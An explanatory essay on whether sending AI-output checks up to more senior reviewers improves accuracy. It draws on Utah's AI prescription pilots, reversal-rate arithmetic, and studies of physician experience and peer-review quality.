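# Does escalating to more senior reviewers improve the checking of AI outputs?

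## What escalation is and what it is meant to do

Escalation means passing a case from one reviewer to a more senior one. Hospitals, courts and social media companies have long done this, and some organisations that check AI outputs now do it too. A first reviewer handles most of the outputs and sends the hard ones up. People who use escalation assume, usually without saying so, that the more senior reviewer is better at telling a good output from a bad one.

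In an invented case, a patient visits a clinic about a sore knee and mentions, on the way out, a mole on her shoulder. An AI system drafts a summary of the visit that describes the mole as harmless and recommends no follow-up. A junior doctor, who spends about two minutes on each draft, notices that the patient mentioned a change in colour. She writes that she would refer the patient and passes the draft to a senior physician, who has twenty-five years in general practice and ten minutes to spare. He reads her note, opens a photograph of the same shoulder from last year, which she had not seen, and concludes that the draft is right. Under the clinic's rules, a disagreement between two doctors goes to the medical director. She reads both notes, sides with the senior physician and signs the summary, which enters the record, where nobody is likely to look at it again.

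Three people, each more senior than the last, have now checked one line of text, and the mole could still be a melanoma. The question with any such arrangement is whether the next reviewer is more accurate or just has more authority.

### What changes on the way up

A tier is one level of reviewers in a hierarchy. The clinic has three tiers, all human, though an AI system can also fill a tier. The junior doctor is the first-line reviewer, which means she sees a case first and either decides it or passes it up. An escalation trigger is the rule or signal that determines which cases go up. In the clinic, the first trigger was her doubt about the colour, and the second was the rule on disagreements.

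People use "more senior" to refer to at least seven differences between reviewers: rank, experience, specialist knowledge, time, information, independence and authority, meaning the power to make a decision binding, whether or not it is correct. A reviewer can have some of these without the others. The senior physician outranked the junior doctor and had practised for longer, but he also had five times as much time and an extra photograph, and she might have done just as well with those. He was less independent than she was, because he read her opinion before forming his own. The medical director had the highest rank and was the only one with authority, but she saw the least evidence.

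So a senior reviewer is a reviewer of higher rank, who may or may not judge more accurately. A specialist is a reviewer with training and practice in the exact kind of case at hand, whatever their rank. A newly qualified dermatologist would be a specialist on this mole; the medical director, if she trained as a surgeon, would not. (For the knee it would be somebody else again.)

Evaluative ability is how well a reviewer tells right outputs from wrong ones. Measuring it requires ground truth, meaning a later or independent fact that shows whether a decision was right. For the mole, that would be a biopsy rather than a fourth doctor's opinion, however eminent the doctor.

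Ground truth lets us measure a reviewer's sensitivity, which is the share of true problems she flags, and her specificity, which is the share of sound cases she leaves unflagged. Suppose the AI system drafts 1,000 summaries and 50 of them contain a real mistake. A reviewer who flags 40 of those 50 and leaves 855 of the 950 sound summaries alone has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. She also sends up the other 95 sound summaries along with the 40 faulty ones, so most of what reaches the next tier has nothing wrong with it. Both measures are needed because a reviewer who flags everything has perfect sensitivity but does nothing to separate faulty summaries from sound ones.

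### Two pilots in Utah

Utah has written tiers of this kind into public contracts. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with a company to relax a rule for a limited time if the agency in charge of that rule also signs. Its first medical pilot, with Doctronic, began in January 2026. Doctronic's AI system renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

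Doctronic set out its review tiers for prescription renewals in a proposal attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The system looks up her latest prescription in a national database, asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness, and decides whether to approve the renewal. A second AI model reviews every conversation for quality. The top tier is a physician who works with Doctronic and holds a Utah licence. Cases reach that physician when the information conflicts, when the clinical picture is too complex, or when the patient's condition suggests trouble with the drug. Patients can also ask for a physician at any point, and a pharmacist with doubts can send a renewal back to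 one. The pharmacist's formal role is odd because pharmacists specialise in medicines but must refer the question to someone else.

The physician reviews less at each successive stage of the pilot. Utah's second kind of pilot, in which an AI system diagnoses mild to moderate acne and issues a first prescription, follows the same pattern. Nolla Health began this pilot in October 2026, and ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports the stages as the company describes them.

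| Stage | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla (first acne prescriptions) |
|---|---|---|
| First | First 250 patients: a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy | First 100 patients: two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before it reaches the patient |
| Second | Next 1,000 patients: physicians review every decision afterwards | Up to 500 patients: a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
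| Third | Monthly review of 5–10% of renewals, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases | Monthly review of a 10% sample, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect |

The state has since tightened Doctronic's first step. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines must now separately reach 250 filled prescriptions before it can move on, and the Office must still approve the move. Nolla needs written approval from the state, 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events.

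Nolla's triggers are simpler than Doctronic's. Its chief medical advisor, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that a case goes to a clinician if the patient doesn't get the results they want or if the treatment is anything other than a cream or gel (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*).

In its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also weighed whether the Doctronic pilot should depend on access to the health record kept by the patient's regular doctor. This question is separate from rank, because an average physician with the record could catch a problem that an excellent one would miss without it.

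About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported that the state knew of no serious safety incident and had no robust evidence of benefit yet. In its own analysis of the cases in which its system and the supervising clinicians disagreed, Doctronic rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". These ratings measure how much harm a disagreement might do, not which side was right.

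### Five purposes

People who set up review tiers usually want several things at once, most commonly fewer errors, consistency, accountability, finality and less use of experts' time. A scheme can do well on one of these goals and badly on another, as the Utah pilots already show for some of them.

The purpose companies talk about most is saving expert time. Doctronic proposed to take over routine renewals so that physicians could attend to harder cases, and Fadul asked whether patients with melanoma want their dermatologists busy with basic acne. But the opening stage of each pilot saves little of that time. At Nolla, two physicians read each prescription, when one could have written it. The saving comes later, as physicians review fewer cases. By Doctronic's third stage, they routinely look at no more than a tenth of renewals, so an error in the rest has to set off a trigger, or worry a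 patient or a pharmacist, before any physician sees it. Because the wish to save time could tempt companies to escalate too rarely, the state tells them to treat an escalation as the tool working correctly, and says it writes the agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less.

Accountability means that an identifiable person or body answers for the decision. In Utah, every AI prescription is issued under a named physician's licence, and patients keep their right to sue for malpractice. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm from the AI system's outputs. None of this requires anyone to have read the prescription. The physician's exposure is also limited, because in the Office's agreement with Doctronic, the licensing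 division agrees not to act against a physician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI system handled, as long as the physician had no direct contact with the patient or another provider. This is in some tension with the Office's public assurance that the licensing standards for these professionals are "untouched". Still, a patient who is harmed knows whom to pursue, so the tier provides accountability even if it never catches an error.

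Finality is the simplest of the five. Disputes have to end, and someone with authority can end them without having better judgment. The state settled the dispute over the Doctronic pilot by using its authority. In April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. They argued in a letter, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI*, that people with medical backgrounds must review every such proposal before it starts. The state refused within about a day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce answered that medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, that a physician was still checking every renewal, and that the board's role was advisory. In a July report that ABC News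 ran as *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the Associated Press described the pilot's overseers as five AI specialists, none of them a doctor.

The doctors had the medical knowledge, then, and other people had the authority. It doesn't follow that the state got it wrong. A third-party report, based on deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave, had identified possible weaknesses when users set out to abuse it, and on that sort of risk an AI specialist may well be a better judge than a family physician. What the refusal did settle was whether the pilot would carry on. (The board has since formed a working group that meets the Office regularly to discuss new proposals.)

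A more modest aim of escalation is consistency. If thirty junior doctors disagree about which moles are worrying, one reviewer who sees all their doubtful cases can make sure that two patients with the same kind of mole get the same answer, though it may be wrong both times. Doctronic's proposal leans towards this aim, since it measures the AI system partly against "physician decision-making patterns", meaning what physicians already do.

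The remaining purpose is to reduce errors, which is what most people want when they ask for a more senior reviewer. The pilots have their weakest measure for this purpose. Nolla's 95% threshold counts agreement with physicians, so an AI system would score 100% if it repeated all the physicians' mistakes and would lose marks for avoiding them. The other safety target, no serious adverse events, is closer to ground truth, but with a hundred patients and a treatment the company calls low risk, the count would probably be zero either way.

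In its proposal, Doctronic cites a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, co-written by its chief executive. The AI system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of the visits. Experts reviewed the cases in which the two differed and judged the AI system's performance superior in 36.1% of them. The company has an interest in that number, and an expert's judgment doesn't establish the correct diagnosis. The figure also doesn't show how many of the remaining cases were ties. But if it is roughly right, a rule that the physician always prevails would have replaced the better diagnosis with the worse one in about a third of the disagreements.

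## Telling better judgment from greater authority

Doctronic's figure doesn't count against escalation as such, because a physician might lose a third of all disagreements and still do well on the particular cases that a good trigger would send up. As a way of reducing errors, escalation rests on four premises:

1. The cases sent up are more often wrong than the rest.
2. The higher tier judges those cases more accurately than the first-line reviewer did.
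3. The higher tier judges them afresh, without leaning on the earlier decision.
4. The higher tier's verdict takes effect.

Only the last of these is about authority, and none of them mentions rank.

If the cases sent up are no more often wrong than the rest, the trigger is useless and the organisation might as well draw cases by lot. The senior reviewer then spends most of her time on decisions that were already sound, and can only spoil them. (Errors that the trigger misses never reach her.)

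Even if the trigger works, escalation improves checking only if the senior reviewer is more accurate on the escalated cases, which are hard ones. A senior physician may judge most moles more accurately than a junior colleague but do no better on the one in fifty that the junior can't decide. Escalating those moles would then replace one guess with another from someone whose time costs more.

A reviewer with better judgment can still add little if they start from the earlier answer. *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (Elmore et al., 2022) tested this on 149 dermatopathologists, who diagnose skin disease under the microscope. Each read 18 biopsies, then read the same 18 again a year or more later. For a random subset, the researchers supplied another specialist's diagnosis, which always differed from the reader's own earlier answer. Readers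 who saw a more severe diagnosis were 52% more likely to raise their own than readers who saw none, and those who saw a milder one were 38% more likely to lower theirs. Some readers abandoned diagnoses they had got right. The effect was much the same among those who had said that earlier opinions did not influence them at all, and The Hospitalist (2022) reported that it did not depend on years of experience. Kathleen Kerr, one of the researchers, told University of Washington Biostatistics that the effect may have been so large because these biopsies are very hard to read, but the cases people escalate are also hard.

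Fingerprint examiners have faced the same problem. According to the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint to Brandon Mayfield, who spent 14 days in custody before the Bureau examined another man's prints and withdrew the match. An international panel that studied the mistake recommended that in designated cases the examiner who verifies a match should not know the earlier examiner's conclusion.

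Finally, a correct verdict has no effect unless someone acts on it. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had one AI model solve 100 olympiad mathematics problems and then gave the same solutions to several AI reviewers. A reviewer could reject a solution and explain why, but the original model wrote the revision and could ignore the criticism. When the reviewer was a second copy of the same model, it rejected 41 of the 48 wrong answers, and in nine of those cases the original model returned its old answer. The reviewer also rejected 18 of the 52 right answers. The original model kept 15 of these and changed three, all of which became wrong. If it had complied with every rejection, accuracy would have fallen below the level with no review. Making a reviewer's verdicts binding therefore helps only when they are accurate enough.

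### Two seniors with the same reversal rate

Few organisations know how often their senior reviewers are right, though most could easily find out how often those reviewers change a decision (the reversal rate). A high reversal rate does not prove that the senior tier catches many errors or that the first tier is poor, though it is easy to read it that way.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 escalated yes-or-no decisions, 200 are wrong. Senior A reverses 60% of the wrong decisions and 10% of the right ones. Senior B reverses 20% of the wrong decisions and 20% of the right ones.

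| | Senior A | Senior B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions fixed (of 200) | 120 | 40 |
| Right decisions broken (of 800) | 80 | 160 |
| Total reversals | 200 | 200 |
| Errors left afterwards | 160 | 320 |

Senior A and Senior B both have a reversal rate of 20%, but Senior A removes a fifth of the errors, while Senior B leaves 120 more than there were before. Senior B has no ability to evaluate the files, since someone who reversed every fifth file without opening it would get the same result on average. An office that recorded only the reversal rate could not tell which senior was better.

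The rate also changes when the same reviewers get different cases. In the United States, state agencies first decide claims for federal disability benefits, and people they refuse can appeal to an administrative law judge. In the late 1970s the agencies began to refuse a larger share of claims. According to GAO's *Results of Required Reviews of Administrative Law Judge Decisions*, this seems to have led the judges to allow a larger share of appeals. We would expect that if the refusals now included more good claims, even if the judges were no more able than before.

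A reversal rate also depends on which cases are counted. When Sonia Sotomayor was nominated to the US Supreme Court, critics pointed out that the Court had reversed three of the five rulings of hers it had reviewed, or 60%. Gamso for the Defense (2009), a legal blog, replied that she had written 232 opinions as an appellate judge, which would make the rate about 1%. Neither figure measures her accuracy, because the Supreme Court picks the cases it hears. The five were not a fair sample of her work, and leaving the other 227 alone doesn't show that the Court checked them.

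In Tanveer's experiment, the AI reviewer that rejected more answers did not improve accuracy more. The copy of the solving model rejected 59 of the 100 answers, including 18 correct ones, and accuracy rose from 52% to 58%, a gain that could easily be chance. A model from a different developer rejected only 28, including one correct answer, and accuracy rose to 64%. A sample of 100 problems is too small to establish that the second reviewer leads to higher final accuracy than the first, but the difference in how many correct answers they rejected is much less likely to be chance.

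### The condition for a net gain

The arithmetic behind Senior A and Senior B works for any reviewer of yes-or-no decisions. Let *p* be the share of escalated decisions that are wrong, *c* the correct-reversal rate (the share of wrong decisions that the higher tier changes) and *b* the false-reversal rate (the share of right decisions that it changes). Out of *N* cases, *Np* are wrong at the start. The higher tier fixes *Npc* of them and breaks *N*(1−*p*)*b* of the others. Errors fall only if it fixes more than it breaks:

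*pc* > (1−*p*)*b*

The reversal rate is the sum of these two terms, *pc* + (1−*p*)*b*, while the net gain is the difference between them, so the reversal rate alone doesn't determine the net gain. The net gain is positive only if more than half of all reversals are right.

Solving for *p* gives a break-even point of *p* = *b*/(*b*+*c*), which is 0.1/0.7, or about 14%, for Senior A and 50% for Senior B. If a better first tier gets only 5% of the 1,000 decisions wrong, Senior A fixes 30 of the 50 errors but breaks 95 of the 950 sound decisions, leaving 115 errors. Senior A is as capable as before, and still much better than chance at telling right from wrong, but now does harm because there are more right decisions to break.

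The same arithmetic applies when AI models review their own answers, though no senior reviewer is involved. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 models reconsider their answers without any new information. Llama-3.1-70B became less accurate on a set of yes-or-no reading questions, even though it corrected 35% of its errors and spoiled only 5.4% of its right answers. At those rates, revision breaks even when a little over 13% of the initial answers are wrong, and only 11% were, so the model fixed 122 answers and spoiled 159. A smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, also corrected 35% of its errors on a set of school mathematics problems, but spoiled 19% of its right answers. Its accuracy still rose by 25.5 percentage points, because more than four-fifths of its initial answers had been wrong.

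*MatSciBench* (2025), a test of reasoning in materials science, reports a similar result. When five models reviewed their own answers, they made 342 worse and improved 233. Scores fell by 2.6% on easy questions, most of which the models had already got right, and by 1.1% on hard ones.

The condition is harder to meet for mathematics problems because they have many possible answers, so a reviewer can correctly reject an answer and still replace it with another wrong one. This happened in 12 of the better reviewer's 28 rejections in Tanveer's experiment. For such problems, *c* must count only changes that reach the right answer.

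A good trigger helps by raising *p*. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) adds this to the condition by multiplying one side by the share of wrong answers that the trigger selects and the other by the share of right answers it selects. Of the earlier 1,000 AI-drafted summaries, the first-line reviewer flagged 40 of the 50 faulty ones and 95 sound ones. If Senior A reviewed all 1,000, they would fix 30 and break 95, as above. If Senior A reviewed only the 135 flagged summaries, about 30% of which are faulty, they would fix 24 and break nine or ten. Senior A's false-reversal rate would probably be higher on the flagged summaries, because a sound summary that worried one doctor may well worry the next. Even so, reviewing them reduces errors as long as Senior A breaks fewer than about a quarter of the sound ones.

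Adding more tiers doesn't solve the problem either. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) models what happens when a model repeatedly reviews its own answer with the same two rates. In the terms used here, the share of errors moves towards the break-even point, *b*/(*b*+*c*), whether it starts above or below it. With a series of reviewers like Senior A, a starting error rate of 20% falls to 16%, then 14.8%, and settles near 14.3%. A starting rate of 5% rises towards the same figure. The calculation assumes that every case is always equally open to correction. In practice, cases that fool one reviewer tend to fool the next, so the actual error rates would differ, but the calculation gives no reason to prefer a taller hierarchy of equally able people.

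### Designs that separate ability from authority

Measuring *c* and *b* requires knowing which decisions were wrong. The simplest method is to treat the senior's verdict as correct, much as Nolla's agreement target does. Every reversal then counts as an error caught and every decision left standing counts as sound, so the senior's correct-reversal rate is 100% and the false-reversal rate is zero by definition. Senior B would get credit for correcting 200 errors after actually fixing 40.

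A large American study shows how much the choice of answer key matters. Around 1980, Congress worried that the judges who hear disability appeals were allowing too many of them, and it ordered a review. The Social Security Administration's *The Bellmon Report*, from 1982, describes a re-review of 3,600 recent decisions by reviewers who did not know what the judge had decided. The judges had allowed 64% of the claims. The Appeals Council, the tier above them, would have allowed 48%. The agency's Office of Assessment, which applied the rules that the state agencies use, would have allowed 13%.

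The report treated the Council's decisions as correct, partly because the Council had the final say, though it put "correct" in quotation marks. By that measure, the judges were wrong in 37% of the claims they had allowed. The report also treated the Office of Assessment as correct about the state agencies' rules. By that measure, 82% of the same allowances were wrong, as were 78% of the allowances the Council itself would have made. Different rules explain some of this disagreement. But the Council and the judges were supposed to apply the same standards, and they still disagreed on about three in ten cases. The Council would have refused some claims the judges had allowed, but it would also have allowed 21% of the claims they had refused.

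Blinding matters because it removes deference. If the Council had known each judge's decision, nobody could tell how much of its agreement came from the evidence and how much from politeness or haste. But a blinded re-review can't establish who was right. The agency still began regular reviews of allowances by the judges and offices with the highest allowance rates. Because these reviews covered only allowances, they could not find claims that judges had wrongly refused.

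In a much rarer kind of comparison, the agency also took some of the case files, removed everything that came from the claimant's appearance in person, and gave them to other judges of the same rank. The original judges had allowed more than 60% of these claims, and the new ones allowed 46%. When the agency also removed all the evidence added since the state agency's last decision, the figure fell to 31%. The Appeals Council, which never saw the claimants either, allowed 48%, very close to the 46% allowed by the lower-ranking judges who worked only from the files. The two sets of files were not identical, so this is only suggestive, but the gap between the original judges and the Council may be due more to meeting the claimant than to rank.

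A senior reviewer's reversals are hard to interpret without a same-rank comparison, because reviewers of equal rank also disagree with one another and with their own earlier decisions. *Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists* cites a study of 187 general pathologists reading skin biopsies, who agreed with their own earlier diagnosis 67% of the time and with one another's 55% of the time. If a senior pathologist changes 40% of the diagnoses on cases like these, a colleague of the first reviewer's rank might have changed as many. A fair test would give such a colleague the same file and the same amount of time as the senior, to measure how much of the senior's advantage remains.

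The way cases are assigned can also distort the comparison. Seniors usually receive harder cases, which make them look worse than they are, or cases with fuller files, which make them look better. An organisation can address both problems by randomly assigning each escalated case to either a senior or a second first-line reviewer. Randomisation can also isolate the effect of a single factor. Elmore and colleagues randomised only whether readers saw an earlier diagnosis, so the shift they found must come from that and not from the readers' skill or the difficulty of the slides. In UCLA Health's *Want a second opinion?*, Elmore concluded that second readers should not see the first opinion if the aim is an independent one.

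All these designs compare reviewers with one another. Only ground truth shows which of them was right, and it is often available only late and for an unrepresentative set of cases. Doctors biopsy moles that somebody already suspects, so they may never biopsy a mole that every reviewer wrongly called harmless. Sometimes ground truth covers only one of the two rates. For instance, appeals by people later proved innocent all started from a wrong conviction, so researchers can use them to measure how often higher courts correct such errors but not how often they overturn sound verdicts. Where the work allows it, evaluators can address these gaps by mixing in cases with known answers, both sound and faulty, without telling reviewers which they are. Tanveer's mathematics problems served this purpose for AI reviewers, because every problem had a numerical answer that a program could check.

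### Jackson's remark and the case for finality

Courts rarely have an answer of that kind. Justice Robert Jackson gave the best-known statement of what this means for the highest tier in *Brown v. Allen* in 1953. He wrote that the Supreme Court was not final because it was infallible, but "infallible only because we are final". The case concerned four Black prisoners whom North Carolina had sentenced to death. The Federal Judicial Center's *Brown v. Allen* explains that each argued that racism had tainted the selection of jurors. After the state courts rejected their claims and the Supreme Court declined to hear them, they asked the lower federal courts to review their convictions.

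Jackson made his argument in the sentences before the famous one. Whenever one court reviews another's decisions, he observed, it reverses some of them because the people on the two courts differ in outlook. But "reversal by a higher court is not proof that justice is thereby better done". If there were a super-Supreme Court, it would reverse many of the Supreme Court's own reversals.

Senior A shows that he was right about the numbers. A second reviewer with the same skill, given Senior A's 200 reversals, would undo 60 of them. Of those 60, 48 would be mistakes, but nobody could tell that from the count. Modern evidence also suggests that outlook affects reversals. *Judges Judging Judges* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2025) studied more than 400,000 federal appeals from 1985 to 2020. Panels whose three judges were all nominated by one party's presidents were 3.5 percentage points more likely to reverse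 a trial judge nominated by the other party's. Trial judges probably don't make more legal errors when the panel above them happens to come from the other party, so a difference in outlook is a more likely explanation.

Jackson claimed only that the Supreme Court's power to reverse lower courts is no evidence of whether it judges better than they do. This is a weaker claim than saying that it judges no better, and much harder to deny.

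The same case also shows how authority can harm someone else's judgment. A federal district judge had given weight to the Supreme Court's refusal to hear the prisoners' cases, and then tried to decide their claims as if the Court had not refused. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting in *Brown v. Allen*, doubted that the judge had put the refusal out of his mind. The judge had little reason to defer to it, since Jackson himself conceded that the justices could not look closely at so many petitions.

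Jackson was arguing for finality, though people often quote his line as a warning against trusting the last word. He wrote that courts should not have to let a prisoner litigate "again and again exactly the same question on the same evidence", partly because a flood of hopeless petitions leaves less attention for the good ones. The legal scholar Paul Bator argued similarly in 1963, as *Preclusion and Criminal Judgment* (2025) notes, that a prisoner who has had a full and fair hearing on a claim should not get another. On this view, ending the argument has value whether or not the last decision was right. Patients, claimants and families need an answer they can act on, and reviewers have other cases.

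The net-gain condition gives another reason to stop adding reviews. After several competent reviewers have checked a set of decisions, few are still wrong, and one more review may introduce more errors than it corrects. Stopping can then leave fewer errors as well as saving work.

Finality does the most harm where a mistake can't be corrected. Admirand and Cohen (2013), in *The Fallibility of Finality*, counted 27 people executed in a single year after the Supreme Court had refused to hear further argument in their cases. When the harm is that serious, the convenience of a settled question matters little, and new evidence should be able to reopen a case. Jackson objected to raising the same question again on the same evidence, but he accepted that a prisoner might come back with newly discovered evidence.

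But a dispute can end at any level, so a good case for finality doesn't by itself justify escalation. If the clinic had made the junior doctor's decision final, the argument over the mole would have ended two steps sooner, with a referral. Jackson's own proposal was similar, since he wanted the lower federal courts to leave alone most of what the state courts had decided.

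## Whether rank and experience bring better judgment

If the clinic had stopped at the junior doctor, it would have missed anything the senior physician and the medical director know that she doesn't. Few organisations measure their reviewers' accuracy, so most go by rank, years of practice or specialism instead. Researchers have tested how well these predict accuracy, mostly among doctors and people who review scientific papers.

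### Years of practice

Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *Systematic Review*, collected 59 articles that related physicians' age or years in practice to their knowledge or the quality of their care. Of the 62 sets of results, 45 (73%) showed more experienced physicians doing worse on at least some measures and no better on the rest. Only two showed performance simply improving with experience. Older doctors did worse in all twelve studies of medical knowledge. In one of these, a survey of 1,211 doctors about heart attacks, those under 40 were more likely to believe in treatments that trials had shown to save lives and less likely to believe in treatments that trials had discredited. Choudhry and colleagues thought the most likely explanation was that doctors assemble a "toolkit" during training and don't update it regularly.

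This evidence is weaker than the count suggests, because 55 of the 62 evaluations measured knowledge or adherence to guidelines, where outdated training shows most. Of the other seven, which followed what happened to patients, four found worse results with experience on some measure and three found no relation. The strongest of these covered 39,007 heart attack patients and found that mortality rose by 0.5% for every year since the doctor had graduated, but the standard error was 0.27%, so the true figure could be close to zero. As Choudhry and colleagues acknowledged, nobody had rigorously tested whether experienced doctors have better judgment in complex cases, which are the cases people escalate.

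Later reviews are more favorable to experience. *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* (2021) covered research published from mid-2004 to late 2020. Of 63 evaluations, 43% linked experience to better care on at least some measures, 35% found no association and 22% linked it to worse care. The clearest benefit was in safety, especially in surgery. Choudhry and colleagues had suggested that the gap might shrink as doctors trained in evidence-based medicine grew older, which may partly explain the change. But the later review also looked at a wider range of outcomes, so the difference between the two reviews' counts doesn't show that doctors' care now holds up better as they age.

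The newest review, *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes* (Heybati, Jacox and colleagues, 2026), covers 17 studies with more than seven million patients. Patients of older surgeons generally had lower mortality, while the three studies of non-surgical care tended to favour younger physicians. None of the 17 studies had a low risk of bias, and their definitions of "old" varied, with some starting at 45 and others at 65. The cutoff matters if surgeons improve for a while and then decline. An earlier meta-analysis, *Association between surgeon age and postoperative complications/mortality*, found that mortality was 1.14 times as high among patients of old surgeons as among patients of middle-aged ones. Young surgeons did about as well as middle-aged ones.

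Surgery also depends on manual skill, which a reviewer of AI outputs doesn't need. The non-surgical results come from work more like a reviewer's, and they give less support to the idea that experience improves performance.

### Practice in the exact kind of case

Comparing older and younger doctors is difficult because they treat different patients. Tsugawa, Newhouse and colleagues (2017), in *Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US*, largely avoided this problem by studying hospitalists, who care for hospital inpatients in scheduled shifts, so patients get whoever is on duty. The study covered 736,537 admissions under 18,854 hospitalists and compared doctors within the same hospital. Within 30 days of admission, 10.8% of patients treated by doctors under 40 had died, compared with 11.1% for doctors in their forties, 11.3% for those in their fifties and 12.1%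 for those 60 and over. If age were the cause, the gap between the youngest and oldest groups would amount to about one extra death for every 77 patients.

The gap between older and younger doctors depended on how many patients they saw. Among doctors with fewer than about 90 admissions a year, the odds that a patient died rose by 19% for every ten years of the doctor's age. Among those with 91 to 200 admissions, the odds rose by 6%. Among those with more than about 200, there was no detectable rise, and their patients had the lowest mortality overall. So an older doctor who still sees many patients seems to do as well as a younger one.

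The shifts make the patients comparable, but the doctors may still differ. Hospitals may give fewer shifts to doctors whose performance is already declining, or doctors with few patients may spend the rest of their time on other work, such as management. Either would produce the same pattern even if practice did nothing to maintain judgment. Still, the pattern raises doubts about many escalation schemes, because the people at the top of them tend to have the smallest caseloads. The clinic's medical director is probably more like the low-volume doctors than the busy ones.

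Other studies of caseload suggest that practice helps most when it is concentrated on one particular task. In *The influence of hospital volume and physician volume on early mortality*, a study of a fast-moving leukaemia, patients whose physicians had treated the most cases had about 10% of the risk of dying within 30 days, after adjustment for other differences, but the estimate is very imprecise, with a range of 2% to 65%. The hospital's caseload and its status as a medical centre were not associated with early deaths. For removal of the pancreas, *Comparison of Mortality Risk With Different Surgeon and Hospital Operative Volumes* estimated that 90-day mortality was between 0.6 and 2.7 percentage points lower with busier surgeons, though the ranges of uncertainty overlapped. But *Clinician Volume and Outcomes Among Patients Admitted to Nursing Homes* found no meaningful difference between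 clinicians who saw many nursing home patients and those who saw few. Patients recovering in nursing homes have many different conditions, so clinicians who see a lot of them may still get little practice at treating any one condition.

### Rank and the quality of reviews

Treating a patient is a different job from checking someone else's work. Peer reviewers at scientific journals are closer to the reviewers in an escalation scheme, and a few journals have scored their reviewers.

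Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, surveyed 306 reviewers for the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* about their careers. The journal's editors routinely scored every review from 1 to 5, and the study compared the survey answers with the scores of 2,856 reviews from a four-year period. Academic rank did not predict better reviews, and neither did formal training in critical appraisal or having led a funded study. Reviewers who worked in a university hospital wrote somewhat better reviews. So did those who served on an editorial board or assessed grant applications, though each of these was linked to better reviews in only one of the study's two comparisons. Reviewers within ten years of finishing their training also did a little better, at least before adjustment for other factors.

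Even taken together, these facts were nearly useless. Given one acceptable and one unacceptable review, a statistical model that used all the survey answers would have picked out the acceptable one about 52% of the time. (The journal had already stopped using people who kept scoring badly, and only 7% of the reviews were unsatisfactory, so the survey may understate what rank would reveal in a less selected group.)

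The four earlier studies that Callaham and Tercier could find also don't show that higher-ranking reviewers do better. At the *BMJ*, Black and colleagues examined reviews of 420 manuscripts and found that reviewers under 40 and those trained in epidemiology or statistics did better, but these traits explained only 2% of the variation in quality. Neither academic post nor the time reviewers said they had spent was associated with quality. At the *Journal of Clinical Investigation*, Stossel found that high-status reviewers wrote the worst reviews and turned down the most requests. Kliewer and colleagues found that review quality scores at a radiology journal fell with reviewers' age, most steeply at about 60, and were unrelated to rank.

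Only Evans and colleagues found characteristics of reviewers that predicted much about the quality of their reviews, and seniority was not one of them. A reviewer who was under 40, worked at a top institution, knew the editor personally and did not know who had written the paper had an 87% chance of producing a good review. A reviewer with none of these characteristics had a 7% chance.

All these scores record what editors thought of a review, and an editor can like a review that is wrong about the paper. *Peer Review in PLoS Medicine* (2007), an editorial on Callaham and Tercier's findings, noted scant evidence that reviewers catch even errors that researchers plant on purpose. So the studies show that editors don't find senior people's reviews more useful, which is weaker evidence than a comparison against ground truth would be.

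In *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences*, Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020) tested beginners as reviewers for ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences. They invited students and recent graduates, mostly from five American universities, to write a trial review of an unpublished paper. Of the 134 who did, 52 wrote reviews that impressed everyone who evaluated them, including many of the papers' own authors. These 52 joined the conference as reviewers, though only 12% of them would have met its usual requirements for volunteers. The senior researchers overseeing the process then rated the conference reviews on a scale from 1 to 3, without knowing which reviewers were the new recruits.

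| Group | How they qualified | Reviewers | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited by the organisers | Several years of publishing and reviewing, above-average earlier reviews, or a recommendation | 2,060 | 2.11 |
| Volunteers | At least two papers at top venues and some earlier reviewing | 952 | 2.02 |
| Novices | A strong trial review | 52 | 2.26 |

The novices had a senior researcher to turn to, more reminders and fewer papers (about three each, while the others averaged more than five). Their papers also matched their interests better. Their reviews were two-thirds longer, which may have led raters to score them too highly. Mentoring alone probably doesn't explain the result, since Houry, Green and Callaham (2012) noted in *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* that earlier (admittedly brief) efforts to train journal reviewers had not improved their reviews. Novelty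 may explain some of it, since at NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, people reviewing for a major conference for the first time also seemed to write better reviews than those who had done it before.

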